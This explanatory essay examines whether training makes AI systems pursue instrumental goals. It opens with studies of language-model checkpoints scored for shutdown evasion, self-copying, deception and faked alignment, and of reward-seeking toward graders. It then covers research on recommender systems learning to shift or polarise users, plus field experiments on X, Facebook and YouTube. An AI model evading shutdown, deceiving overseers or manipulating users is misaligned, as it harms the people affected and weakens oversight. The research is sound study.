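The theorems describe policies that are already optimal. Alparslan and colleagues instead studied what happened to a real language model during training. They used OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose developers released checkpoints (saved copies) from several stages. The model first went through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate example answers, and then direct preference optimisation, in which it learned to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model received a reward when an automatic check, such as running its code, confirmed that its answer was right.

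The researchers gave 16 checkpoints the same 76 prompts from the InstrumentalEval benchmark. The prompts test whether a model's answers show any of six kinds of behaviour: evading shutdown, hacking, copying itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned and deceiving people. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted the answers that scored at least 0.5.

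| Checkpoint | Answers showing such behaviour |
|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% |
| After preference optimisation | 38.2% |
| RLVR step 175 | 34.2% |
| RLVR step 200 | 46.1% |
| RLVR step 800 | 22.4% |
| RLVR step 1,375 | 17.1% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

Alparslan and colleagues conclude that the behaviour rose early in RLVR and then fell, but the evidence for the fall is much stronger. Most of the rise came from preference optimisation, before RLVR began. The peak at step 200 was only six prompts above the level at the start of RLVR, and the checkpoint just before the peak was below that level. The researchers also used a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose judgements matched GPT-4o's on just 55% of the answers from step 200, compared with 88% of those from the final model.

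Between fine-tuning and the final model, 13 prompts stopped producing the behaviour and 3 started. Statistical tests suggest a fall this large would be unlikely by chance. In a larger model from the same family, with 32 billion adjustable numbers instead of 7 billion, the rate fell from 35.5% to 22.4% between the same two stages. The researchers did not test the larger model between those stages.

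The researchers limited every response to 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, which could have exaggerated the fall. If later training made the model reason at greater length, the limit might have cut off more of its responses before they described a plan.

The fall is also only limited evidence against instrumental convergence. In a typical maths problem, the model's answer determines its reward directly, not through any effect on the model's survival or resources, so there is no instrumental incentive for control that training could reinforce. Alparslan and colleagues likewise note that checking answers to maths and coding problems gives a model little direct reason to acquire resources or preserve itself. Their result is evidence that RL does not make a model express such goals whatever the training task, but it provides little evidence about agents trained in a world they can alter.

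Training might also favour a more general motive. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tested whether RL makes models care about whatever their grader rewards. The researchers took OpenAI's o3 model at four points in a training run that had no safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that someone else, such as its users, wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. But vigji (2026) tried the same method on OLMo 3 before and after RLVR in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and did not find the effect, so RLVR alone does not seem enough to produce reward-seeking.

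Variety in training could be part of the explanation. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

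Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts, spread evenly over 10 environments. It has 1,000 chances to learn a trick that works in only one of them. With the same number of attempts spread over 1,000 environments, it has only 10 chances to learn each local trick, but a strategy that works everywhere can still earn reward on all 10,000 attempts.

*Physics of RL* describes a separate toy model with a similar result. In this model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, as long as the training is diverse enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more diverse the training must be.

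The reasoning in both frameworks should also apply to environment shaping, though neither is specifically about it. A robot that trains in many different warehouses has many more chances to learn to clear whatever is in its way than to learn that moving a particular shelf will help. A model that learned to seek reward could go further and alter anything, including things it had never touched in training, if it expected the change to raise its score. Even with varied training, though, a robot will learn to go round obstacles if its designers put them back before every delivery.

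## Would a recommender system learn to make its users easier to satisfy?

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that the software that selects posts and videos on social media can get more clicks by changing its users. Designers typically build this software to maximise clicks, and Russell writes that the solution is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people what they already like. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he blames such algorithms for, among other things, a resurgence of fascism.

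Two years later, zdgroff (2021) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* zdgroff accepted that a sophisticated enough system would do this, but suspected that current ones did not. zdgroff's reasons were that it is hard to make people more predictable, and that any gain might be tiny compared with the noise in the data and the benefit of showing people what they would click on today. zdgroff also distinguished changing what people want from telling them about something new. Someone who discovers a channel may watch dozens of its videos without any change in what they want.

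One commenter offered a simpler explanation than Russell's. People click on extreme political content, so an algorithm that maximises clicks shows it to them, and it makes them more extreme. The change in what people want or choose is a by-product in this account, whereas in Russell's it is part of the reason that training favours the content. Both accounts predict the same feed and the same radicalised user. To tell them apart, the commenter suggested letting the algorithm choose between an item that people are likely to click on and one that is less likely to be clicked on but polarises those who do click. An algorithm that gains only from immediate clicks should choose the first.

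### How far ahead a recommender has to look

An example with invented numbers shows when the second item would be worth choosing. Suppose that a user clicks on ordinary items half the time and on extreme items 30% of the time. Once she has seen ten extreme items, she clicks on extreme items 80% of the time. Over N recommendations, where N is at least 10, the expected clicks are:

ordinary items only: 0.5N

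extreme items only: 3 + 0.8(N − 10)

The first ten extreme items bring 3 clicks, 2 fewer than ordinary items would. Each later extreme item brings 0.3 of a click more than an ordinary one, so the recommender makes up the loss at the 17th recommendation. Extreme items bring 7.8 clicks over 16 recommendations, against 8 for ordinary items, and 75 clicks over 100 recommendations, against 50. Shifting the user therefore increases the clicks counted in training only if training counts about 17 recommendations or more.

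A discount factor has a similar effect. If the recommendations never end, shifting the user is worthwhile when 0.3 + 0.5γ¹⁰ is more than 0.5, which requires γ to be above about 0.91.

The change also has to last. If the user returned to her old tastes after six more recommendations, the recommender would gain 1.8 clicks from the change, less than the 2 it gave up.

A short horizon removes the reason to shift this user, but it does not protect every user. If she had clicked on extreme items 60% of the time from the start, a recommender that counted only the next click would have shown them to her, and she would have changed just as much.

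### Incentives that training hides

A recommender system may never learn to change its users, even when doing so would improve its performance. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied what determines whether it does. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in the data or users a learning system encounters, caused by the system's own outputs. A news service can change what its readers are interested in, and it can also change who its readers are, for instance if inflammatory articles attract people with extreme views and put moderates off. Such shifts can be welcome, as when drivers brake on hearing a collision alarm and avoid the crash it predicted.

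Everitt and colleagues' diagrams show whether an agent could gain by influencing something. Krueger and colleagues also ask whether the agent would learn to do it. They call an incentive "revealed" if, with unlimited training, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and "hidden" if it would not. A recommender that learns only from the response to each separate item usually can't learn that today's item affects next week's clicks, so its incentive to change users stays hidden. A designer may unknowingly depend on this, then reveal the incentive by making a harmless-looking change to the training.

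To find out which changes do so, the researchers built "unit tests", tiny environments where a learner exposed to the incentive should act on it. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best guess is 0 for each. But if it guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. Guessing just above 0.5 adds only about 0.25 to the current expected squared error, so a learner that took future error into account might make a worse guess now to make its future task easier.

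In the other test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last time | 0 | ½ |
| Defected last time | −1 | −½ |

Defecting raises the agent's reward by ½ now and lowers it by 1 at the next step. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, so the agent should always defect, and it passes the test if it does. Cooperation represents accepting a loss now to change later conditions, which the designers of a short-sighted recommender want it to avoid.

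Agents with ordinary training nearly always passed. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. The rewards stayed the same, and each learner still counted only its immediate reward. Yet with large populations and frequent copying, the agents often learned to cooperate. A learner that had recently cooperated was in a better position when the outer loop compared scores, so the copying spread its policy.

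The outer loop's longer time horizon does not explain every failure, because agents sometimes failed even when the copying happened at every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop also picked up a correlation between cooperation and good scores, which arises because an agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago. They found the same problem in plain Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 and no outer loop. Such an agent usually repeats its last action, so it mostly compares the reward of 0 for repeated cooperation with the −½ for repeated defection. When the researchers gave it a particular starting experience, it cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. Otherwise, it always learned to defect. A discount factor of 0 therefore usually makes a learner ignore the future, but does not guarantee it.

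The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through parallel copies of the environment, so that the next learner benefits from a change instead of the learner that made it. In both unit tests, this brought the unwanted behaviour close to its level without an outer loop. However, with ten learners and copying at every step, the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With swapping, no Q-learning agent cooperated in more than half of the rounds.

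### A simulated news service

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives, the recommender puts an article in the top position, and the user clicks on an article according to her type's interests. Users change according to two rules. The more a type of user likes the top article, the more likely that type is to come back, and seeing a topic at the top always increases a type's interest in it. The second rule is based on research showing that people find a claim more believable when they have encountered it before.

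The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks. With population-based training, its predictions became accurate sooner, the mix of users and their interests changed faster, and their interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the service typically had only one type of user left.

The researchers built the shift into this environment, so users would change under any recommender. The evidence about incentives is therefore the extra change that came with the outer loop. Among recommenders with the same accuracy, users changed more with the outer loop when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. The researchers conclude that only fairly strong learners pick up the incentive. But the comparison can't fully separate cause from effect, because users who are all alike are easier to predict, which raises accuracy. The pattern appeared only when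 the user types began about equally common and the mix of users changed faster than their interests.

Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the change in users with population-based training, and without population-based training it mainly slowed learning. The parallel copies of the service had become different from one another, so a policy that suited one copy's users might not suit those of the next. A real platform would have the same difficulty, since it can't give its recommender several identical sets of users.

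### User tampering

Krueger and colleagues' recommender was rewarded for accurate predictions. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, examined one that uses RL to collect as many clicks as possible over time. They begin with a diagram of causes and effects. A simple version would contain only the recommendations, the record of what the user clicked on, and the reward. But suppose that Alice and Bob have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. Their records are identical, but Alice is likelier to click on an article about national politics. The diagram therefore needs the user's hidden interests, and with those included it has two kinds of path from a recommendation to later reward:

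recommendation → record of clicks → reward

recommendation → user's interests → later clicks → reward

Designers want a recommender to earn reward by serving the user's existing interests. But its recommendations can also change those interests, which may give it an instrumental control incentive, meaning an incentive to influence them as a means to more reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" if changing the user's interests would raise the expected reward. They say that a recommender "exploits" it if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on interests. This definition tests whether training selected the behaviour because of its effect on the user.

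In the simulation, the recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns 1 point per click. Its only inputs are how many items it has shown from each source and how many the user clicked on. There are five kinds of user. The strongly left-wing user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing item and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. The centrist clicks on centrist items 40% of the time and on the others 20% of the time.

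Kasirzadeh and Evans also built in a rule for polarisation, inspired by studies in which exposure to opposing views on social media made people more partisan. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing item, her chance of clicking on left-wing items is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, though the chance can't rise above 75%. Right-wing users react to left-wing items in the same way, and centrists do not change.

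Suppose the factor is always 1.1. Thirty left-wing items would bring 12 clicks from the strongly left-wing user. Showing her seven right-wing items first would bring only 0.7 of a click, but it would raise her chance of clicking on left-wing items to the 75% limit. The remaining 23 items, all left-wing, would then bring 17.25 clicks, for a total of about 18.

A recommender trained with Q-learning learned this kind of strategy. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist items. In the second quarter it mainly showed them right-wing items, which they seldom clicked on. In the second half it showed them left-wing items, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it showed centrists what they liked. It followed the same three phases with kinds of user that were not included in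 its training.

This is close to the test suggested on the forum. The recommender chose items that users were unlikely to click immediately, so immediate clicks can't explain the choice. It did not do this with centrists, whom it could not change. Kasirzadeh and Evans's own definition of exploitation would suggest also training a recommender in a world without the polarisation rule. They did not do this, but the centrists partly substitute for that comparison.

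The strategy earned not much more total reward than a crude alternative that recommended at random for the first ten items and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans consider this more worrying, since the recommender repeatedly learned to polarise users when it could have done about as well without learning to. However, the random phase also showed partisan users some opposing items and so polarised them by accident. A fairer comparison would be with the best policy that never shows partisan users opposing items.

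The study used a simple form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best policy, to find out whether tampering was the best policy in the simulation. Large recommenders use neural networks, which come with no such guarantee. The result shows that the incentive to tamper existed in the simulation and that a system could learn to tamper with enough training, but it gives little idea of how easily a commercial system would.

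### Penalising a change in preferences

A recommender may learn to change its users. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell et al., 2022) presents a method for predicting such changes before the recommender is released and training it to avoid them.

The researchers first model how users' preferences change. A neural network uses records of what users saw and chose to estimate each user's preferences at the next step. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the researchers assume that the better an item matches a user's preferences, the more likely she is to pick it. They train the network until its estimates, combined with this assumption, predict the choices users made. They can then simulate a new recommender. At each step, the recommender picks items to show, and the researchers predict the user's choice and update her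 estimated preferences.

The second step is to decide which changes to worry about. Carroll and colleagues do not try to define a bad change. They name a few "safe shifts" and treat a large departure from these as a warning. One safe shift is no change at all from the user's starting preferences. The other is the change she would undergo with a recommender that picked items at random, which the researchers call her natural preference shift. They then train the recommender on the sum of three quantities:

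engagement, judged by her current preferences

\+ engagement with the same items, judged by her starting preferences

\+ engagement with the same items, judged by her natural preferences

In an invented example, a recommender that has changed a user's tastes might score 0.9 for engagement from the user as she is now, but 0.1 and 0.2 on the other two measures, for a total of 1.2. A recommender that scored 0.6 on all three would do better overall, with 1.8, despite attracting less engagement from her now.

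The researchers tested the method on simulated users whose preferences are directions on a circle. Users' choices are more predictable in two regions of the circle, and much more so in one of them. With a random recommender, most users drifted towards the less predictable of these two regions. An RL recommender without a penalty pushed them towards the more predictable one. A short-sighted recommender did the same, but less strongly, even though it had no incentive to prepare users for later recommendations.

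| Recommender | Engagement by current preferences | By starting preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| RL, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| RL, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The users of the unpenalised RL recommender came to engage heavily with items that their earlier selves would, on balance, not have liked. The penalty prevented this, but lowered engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, but it is about 30%. Engagement with the penalised recommender was only about 8% lower than with a short-sighted recommender without a penalty, so a company that had not yet switched to RL would lose much less engagement.

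Those figures come from recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. A company would more likely have to train on a learned model of its users, so the researchers tried that too. The penalty then reduced engagement by about 14%, from 6.40 to 5.48, and still kept preferences much closer to the safe shifts. The learned model overestimated the unpenalised recommender's total score, at 7.17 instead of the true 3.36, but it ranked the two recommenders correctly.

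The penalty can also discourage good changes. If a well-chosen series of recordings led a user to love opera, her preferences would have departed from both safe shifts. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a similar problem with rewarding a recommender according to a fixed model of what the user wanted at the start. If she became interested in politics on her own, the recommender would go on showing her very little of it. Krueger and colleagues note that having no incentive to change people's preferences is different from having an incentive to preserve them, and often better. The penalty creates some incentive to preserve preferences, because it rewards the recommender for keeping users near a baseline. Carroll and colleagues say that they do not want a system that actively keeps preferences static, so they present their safe shifts as a first attempt. Deciding which shifts are wrong requires a judgement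 from outside the model.

### Every simulation assumes how people change

The three simulations model users' responses to recommendations differently. In Krueger and colleagues' news service, seeing a topic makes users more interested in it. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, seeing the other side's articles makes partisans more attached to their own side. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, users drift towards preferences that they expect their feed to satisfy.

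These assumptions determine what a recommender can learn. If each item the strongly left-wing user saw made her 10% more likely to click on items from the same source, seven right-wing items would raise her chance of clicking on right-wing items from 10% to about 19%, still far below her 40% for left-wing ones. Seven left-wing items would raise that 40% to the 75% limit. The best policy would then be to show her left-wing items from the beginning, without the middle phase of the tampering strategy.

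The user would still end up just as polarised. But the recommender would have learned the same policy if it could not change her at all, so it would not be exploiting user tampering under Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition. With this assumption, an outsider could not tell from the recommendations whether a system was only matching her taste or also benefiting from changing it.

Some researchers simulate users with language models instead of hand-written rules. In one experiment from *SimUSER* (2025), 50 simulated users browsed a service that recommended only action and horror films. As they browsed, they gave higher ratings to those genres, particularly after more than 20 pages, and generally lower ratings to very different ones. This fits Krueger and colleagues' assumption better than Kasirzadeh and Evans's. But a language model may just reproduce what people have written about how tastes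 develop. *SimUSER* also calls for further validation on other data.

Carroll and colleagues' method avoids part of the problem because it learns from records how preferences change. But they tested it only on simulated users, in a setting they chose so that an RL recommender would act on its incentive to change users. They also had to assume how users choose. The method still worked when this assumption was moderately wrong, but did worse as the error grew. Only evidence from real platforms can show which of these assumptions is most accurate.

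### Users who leave, resist or plan ahead

Most of these simulated people are also unusually passive. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, users must pick something at every step, and in Kasirzadeh and Evans's, users stay for all 30 recommendations however little they like them.

The risk that a user will leave can remove the incentive to shift her preferences. Suppose the user in the earlier example has a 2% chance of quitting for good after each of the first ten extreme items, and would never quit otherwise. Shifting her then increases the expected total number of clicks only from the 25th recommendation, instead of the 17th. If the chance of quitting is 5%, she has only a 60% chance of remaining after ten items. Each later recommendation then brings an expected 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48, clicks, which is less than the 0.5 from an ordinary item, so shifting her never increases the expected total,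 no matter how many recommendations are counted.

This protection depends on how the recommender is scored. Suppose half of a service's 100 users click 80% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. If the second half leave, the service's clicks per round fall from 55 to 40, but its click rate rises from 55% to 80%. Driving those users away would therefore lower the recommender's score if it were scored on total clicks, but raise it if it were scored on click rate or accuracy. Krueger and colleagues modelled the second danger.

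*Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a survey of recommender systems built on AI agents, describes newer simulators in which satisfaction and fatigue affect whether a user ends a session. Repeating the user-tampering experiment with these simulated users would show whether the middle phase still occurs when users can leave during it.

Users can also stay and resist by clicking less. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models an opinion as a number from −1 to 1. Each click moves a user's opinion to a weighted average of her original opinion, her latest opinion and the item's position, with weights of 0.25, 0.2 and 0.55 in the main example. When she does not click, she drifts back towards her original opinion. A user who starts at −1 and keeps clicking on items at +1 ends up at about 0.38, on the other side of the issue.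 A user who gradually stops clicking returns to −1.

Mollabagher and Naghizadeh also modeled a user who cuts back only when she notices that her opinion has drifted too far. In their example, this gave her more benefit than either always clicking or stopping altogether, because she could keep enjoying the service while limiting the change. She has to know her original opinion and notice the drift, which may be difficult if her views change slowly. The platform earned most from users who always clicked and least from those who stopped. But the platform in their model does not plan around users' resistance, so the model can't show whether a learning recommender would stop trying to change them or find slower changes that they did not notice.

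A more calculating user might try to train the recommender. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models people who decide rationally whether to open an item but then stay with it on impulse. Suppose a tempting video keeps a user watching for 10 minutes and a worthwhile one for 8. If she always opens both, a recommender that maximises viewing time will show her the tempting one. To change that, she has to open the tempting one less than 80% of the time, so that it averages less than 8 minutes of viewing each time it is shown.

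Refusing costs her some enjoyment now, so whether it is worthwhile depends on her own horizon. If people who want the tempting video dominate the recommender's expectations, she should refuse it only if her horizon is longer than:

value of worthwhile item / (value of worthwhile item − value of tempting item)

A user who values the items at 10 and 8 will steer the recommender only if she looks more than 5 steps ahead. If she values them at 10 and 9, she gains less by steering, so she has to look more than 10 steps ahead. A user with a shorter horizon just watches the items the recommender favors.

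Shirali finds that users can steer a recommender more easily if they can send a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest. With values of 10 and 8 and a signal whose effort counts as 0.5, the horizon users need falls from 5 steps to about 2. A recommender with a longer horizon can also be easier to steer in some cases, because it takes more account of what a refusal reveals about the user. So although a long horizon makes changing users worthwhile for the recommender, it does not always work against them.

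In Shirali's model, users' interests stay fixed during a session, so the model covers how users can steer a recommender but not whether the recommender would learn to change what they want. Modelling both together would be difficult, because strategic users make their preferences harder to infer. Someone who skips a video she would enjoy, to improve her feed, leaves the same record as someone who has lost interest in it. A system trained to penalise preference shifts could misclassify her strategy as a change of taste.

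## Do recommender systems change their users in practice?

Platforms regularly retrain their recommenders on what users watch and buy, which depends partly on what earlier versions recommended. This feedback loop can change users even if training never favoured the recommender for changing them.

### What retraining does to variety

*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) simulates an online shop using the purchase records of 2,191 Amazon customers. The items are product categories, such as coffee or vitamins. For each purchase, a simulated customer picks from a list of 20 recommendations with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate. Otherwise she picks from a pool made up of 40% generally popular items, 40% items she has often bought before and 20% items new to her. The recommender retrains every month for two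 years.

The researchers measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly and approaches 1 when nearly all of them go to a single item. A customer who has bought four items once each has a Gini of 0. If she has bought one of them seven times and the other three once each, it is 0.45. They calculated a Gini for each customer's purchases and another for the whole shop's sales.

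Following recommendations made each customer's purchases more even. Customers who always followed them had an average Gini coefficient 11% to 35% lower than those who never did, depending on the recommender. But most recommenders made the shop's overall sales up to 28% less varied. LightGCN, which had the largest effect, came to recommend only the 20 most popular items, and the overlap between customers' purchases rose by 110%. The most accurate recommender, NeuMF, left the overall spread of sales about the same and reduced the overlap between customers' purchases by up to a third.

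Four months later, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) revised the first of these findings. The study added listening records from the music service Last.fm and tracked variety month by month, instead of only comparing adoption rates at the end. At every adoption rate, each person's consumption became less even over time. People who followed more recommendations started with a more even mix, but lost variety in much the same way as everyone else. For example, if the Gini of keen followers rises from 0.40 to 0.50 while that of other customers rises from 0.50 to 0.60, the keen followers still have more variety at the end, as the earlier study found, but both groups have lost variety.

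The 2026 study attributes this narrowing to the feedback loop, but recommendations can't be the whole cause. The adoption rates it tested include zero, at which customers ignore the recommender. Simulated customers who choose for themselves draw heavily on their past favourites, so repeat purchases accumulate anyway. The individual Gini also counts only items a person has bought, so someone who buys only coffee scores 0, the value for perfectly even consumption. In the Last.fm runs, one recommender lowered the individual Gini mainly by spreading people's listening more evenly over music they already played.

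The evidence that recommendations concentrate demand across a whole catalogue is better, because the effect grew as more people followed them. With one recommender on the Amazon data, the shop's Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody did. The effect was much weaker for music, where the overlap between listeners rose by 15% at most. The concentration was a by-product of recommenders that learned to predict purchases and gained nothing by narrowing people's choices.

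### Turning X's algorithm on and off

These simulated customers have no opinions to change. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied real people on X, formerly Twitter, in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*. In 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed, which showed the latest posts from accounts they followed, and an algorithmic feed, which reordered those posts and added posts from other accounts. This choice let the researchers run an experiment without the company's help. They paid active users in the United States to use a randomly assigned feed for an average of seven weeks. About three-quarters of the 4,965 people who completed the study had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand.

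This design amounts to two experiments, one turning the algorithm on for people who had not been using it and the other turning it off for people who had.

| | Began chronological, stayed | Began chronological, switched | Began algorithmic, stayed | Began algorithmic, switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
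| Did not view Ukraine's president positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Turning the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on an index combining all of these questions. That is enough to take someone from the median to about the 55th percentile. Turning the algorithm off moved the same index by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. The second experiment had about three times as many participants as the first, so a small sample does not explain this result. Neither change affected which party people supported or how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than the other.

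To find out why the effect ran only one way, Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension, which some participants installed, to record the first 100 posts in each participant's algorithmic and chronological feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Posts from political activists made up 27.3% of the algorithmic feed and 21.5% of the chronological one, while posts from news organisations made up 11.3% and 26.7%, respectively.

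People who switched to the algorithmic feed also began to follow more conservative activists. Because the chronological feed is drawn from the accounts a user follows, this changed what she would see if she turned the algorithm off. After the seven weeks, the chronological feeds of people who had switched contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not. People who turned the algorithm off did not noticeably change the kinds of accounts they followed. The algorithm's effect on whom a user follows can therefore continue after she turns it off, much as a beaver's dam outlasts the beaver in ecological inheritance.

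This explanation fits the data, but the experiment did not test it directly, because no participant had the algorithm turned on and then off again. People who choose a chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways that affect how they respond. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control. The evidence on what people's feeds contained comes from a small part of the sample, since only 599 people ran the extension at the end.

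On X, opinions moved in one political direction, mostly among Republicans and independents, and partisanship stayed the same. This does not closely match Stuart Russell's account, in which a recommender pushes people towards either extreme because extreme users are easier to predict. The shift looks more like a by-product of the posts the algorithm promoted. But the researchers did not measure whether users had become easier to predict, so their results do not rule out Russell's account.

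### Why other experiments found less

In a large experiment during the 2020 US election, researchers moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from algorithmic to chronological feeds. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more untrustworthy content, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023) describes a related study of 23,000 Facebook users in which some people saw no reshared posts for three months. They saw much less political news, but their attitudes did not detectably change either.

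*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments, with 8,883 people in total, on a website built to resemble YouTube. In the first three, each participant watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more. After each video, the site recommended four videos. A balanced recommender offered two from each side of the debate, while a slanted one offered three that agreed with the video just watched and one that did not.

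The slanted recommender is less one-sided than it sounds because it switches sides when the viewer does. A viewer who starts with a liberal video and then chooses at random from its recommendations has a 75% chance of picking another liberal video. The chance of picking a liberal video falls to about 63% for her second choice, 56% for her third and 53% for her fourth. Over the four choices, she picks liberal videos 62% of the time on average, compared with 50% under the balanced recommender.

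Real participants' choices shifted by similar or smaller amounts. Slanted recommendations raised the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives' choices by 12. Most comparisons showed no detectable effect on participants' opinions, although the experiments were large enough to reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one of the three experiments, conservatives moved by 0.03, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved by 0.05, both in a conservative direction. In the fourth experiment, Liu and colleagues showed some people a series of increasingly extreme videos and again found little effect.

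Participants spent about 23 minutes on the site, so these experiments can't rule out an effect that builds up over months. But that was long enough for a video to persuade some people. Moderates' opinions differed depending on whether their opening video was liberal or conservative, and this effect was two or three times as large as the smallest recommender effect the experiments could reliably detect. By contrast, adding one more video from the same side to each set of recommendations made little further difference.

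*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) studied the real YouTube with automated accounts instead of volunteers. Four bots watched the same 60 videos from a real person's viewing history. One then continued with the videos the person had watched next, while the others followed simple rules, such as always playing the top recommendation in the sidebar. The researchers repeated this for 125 histories, including 93 from heavy viewers of far-right videos.

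The bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the person had chosen, and the gap was widest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In another experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, though some remained on the homepage for much longer.

This is good evidence about what YouTube recommended in early 2023, but much weaker evidence about how recommendations affect people, because a bot's preferences can't change. Hosseinmardi and colleagues treat the person's viewing history as a record of her own preferences. Earlier recommendations may have helped to form those preferences, and the method cannot detect this. Moderate recommendations do not rule out user tampering either. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the recommender showed partisans items from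 the other side before returning to items from their own, so its suggestions would have looked balanced for a while. A later swing towards partisan videos would have been a warning sign, but Hosseinmardi and colleagues found no such trend over the 60 videos they observed.

### Can these results all be right?

The results differ partly because the experiments started with people in different situations, lasted for different times and measured different things.

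| Experiment | Starting point | Exposure | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, algorithm turned on | Chronological feed | About 7 weeks | Some policy views moved; partisanship did not |
| X, algorithm turned off | Algorithmic feed | About 7 weeks | None detected |
| Facebook and Instagram, algorithm turned off | Algorithmic feed | Up to 3 months | None detected |
| YouTube-style site | New site, existing opinions | About 23 minutes | Very small or none |
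| YouTube bots | Copied viewing histories | 60 videos in the main experiment | Not measurable |

A short exposure could explain why Liu and colleagues found so little, but it cannot explain the Meta result, since that experiment lasted longer than the one on X. A better explanation is that Facebook and Instagram users had already been using an algorithmic feed, and they kept their friends and followed accounts when the researchers turned the algorithm off. The matching experiment on X started the same way and also had a null result. Gauthier and colleagues also point out that polarisation fell in a 2018 experiment in which people stopped using Facebook altogether, losing access to the accounts they followed as well as the algorithm.

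Whether a study finds an effect also depends on which outcome it measures. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* observes that stable political attitudes generally do not respond to short-term changes in a product. On X, party support and feelings about the parties did not change either. The views that did change were about policy priorities and recent news, on which people may be less settled. Feelings can also change briefly without a lasting effect. According to *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, users tended to feel better about their own political side and worse about the other after reading posts chosen by an engagement-based algorithm than after reading posts from their chronological feed. It is unclear whether such feelings build up over time.

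On Facebook and Instagram, the chronological feed contained more untrustworthy content than the algorithmic one, so it was not a neutral baseline, and removing the algorithm may have had several effects that cancelled out. The experiments on X, Facebook and Instagram also changed what individuals saw while leaving the rest of the platform as it was. If an algorithm promotes angry posts, people may write more of them, and users with a chronological feed will then read them too. Comparing users with and without the algorithm will miss that effect.

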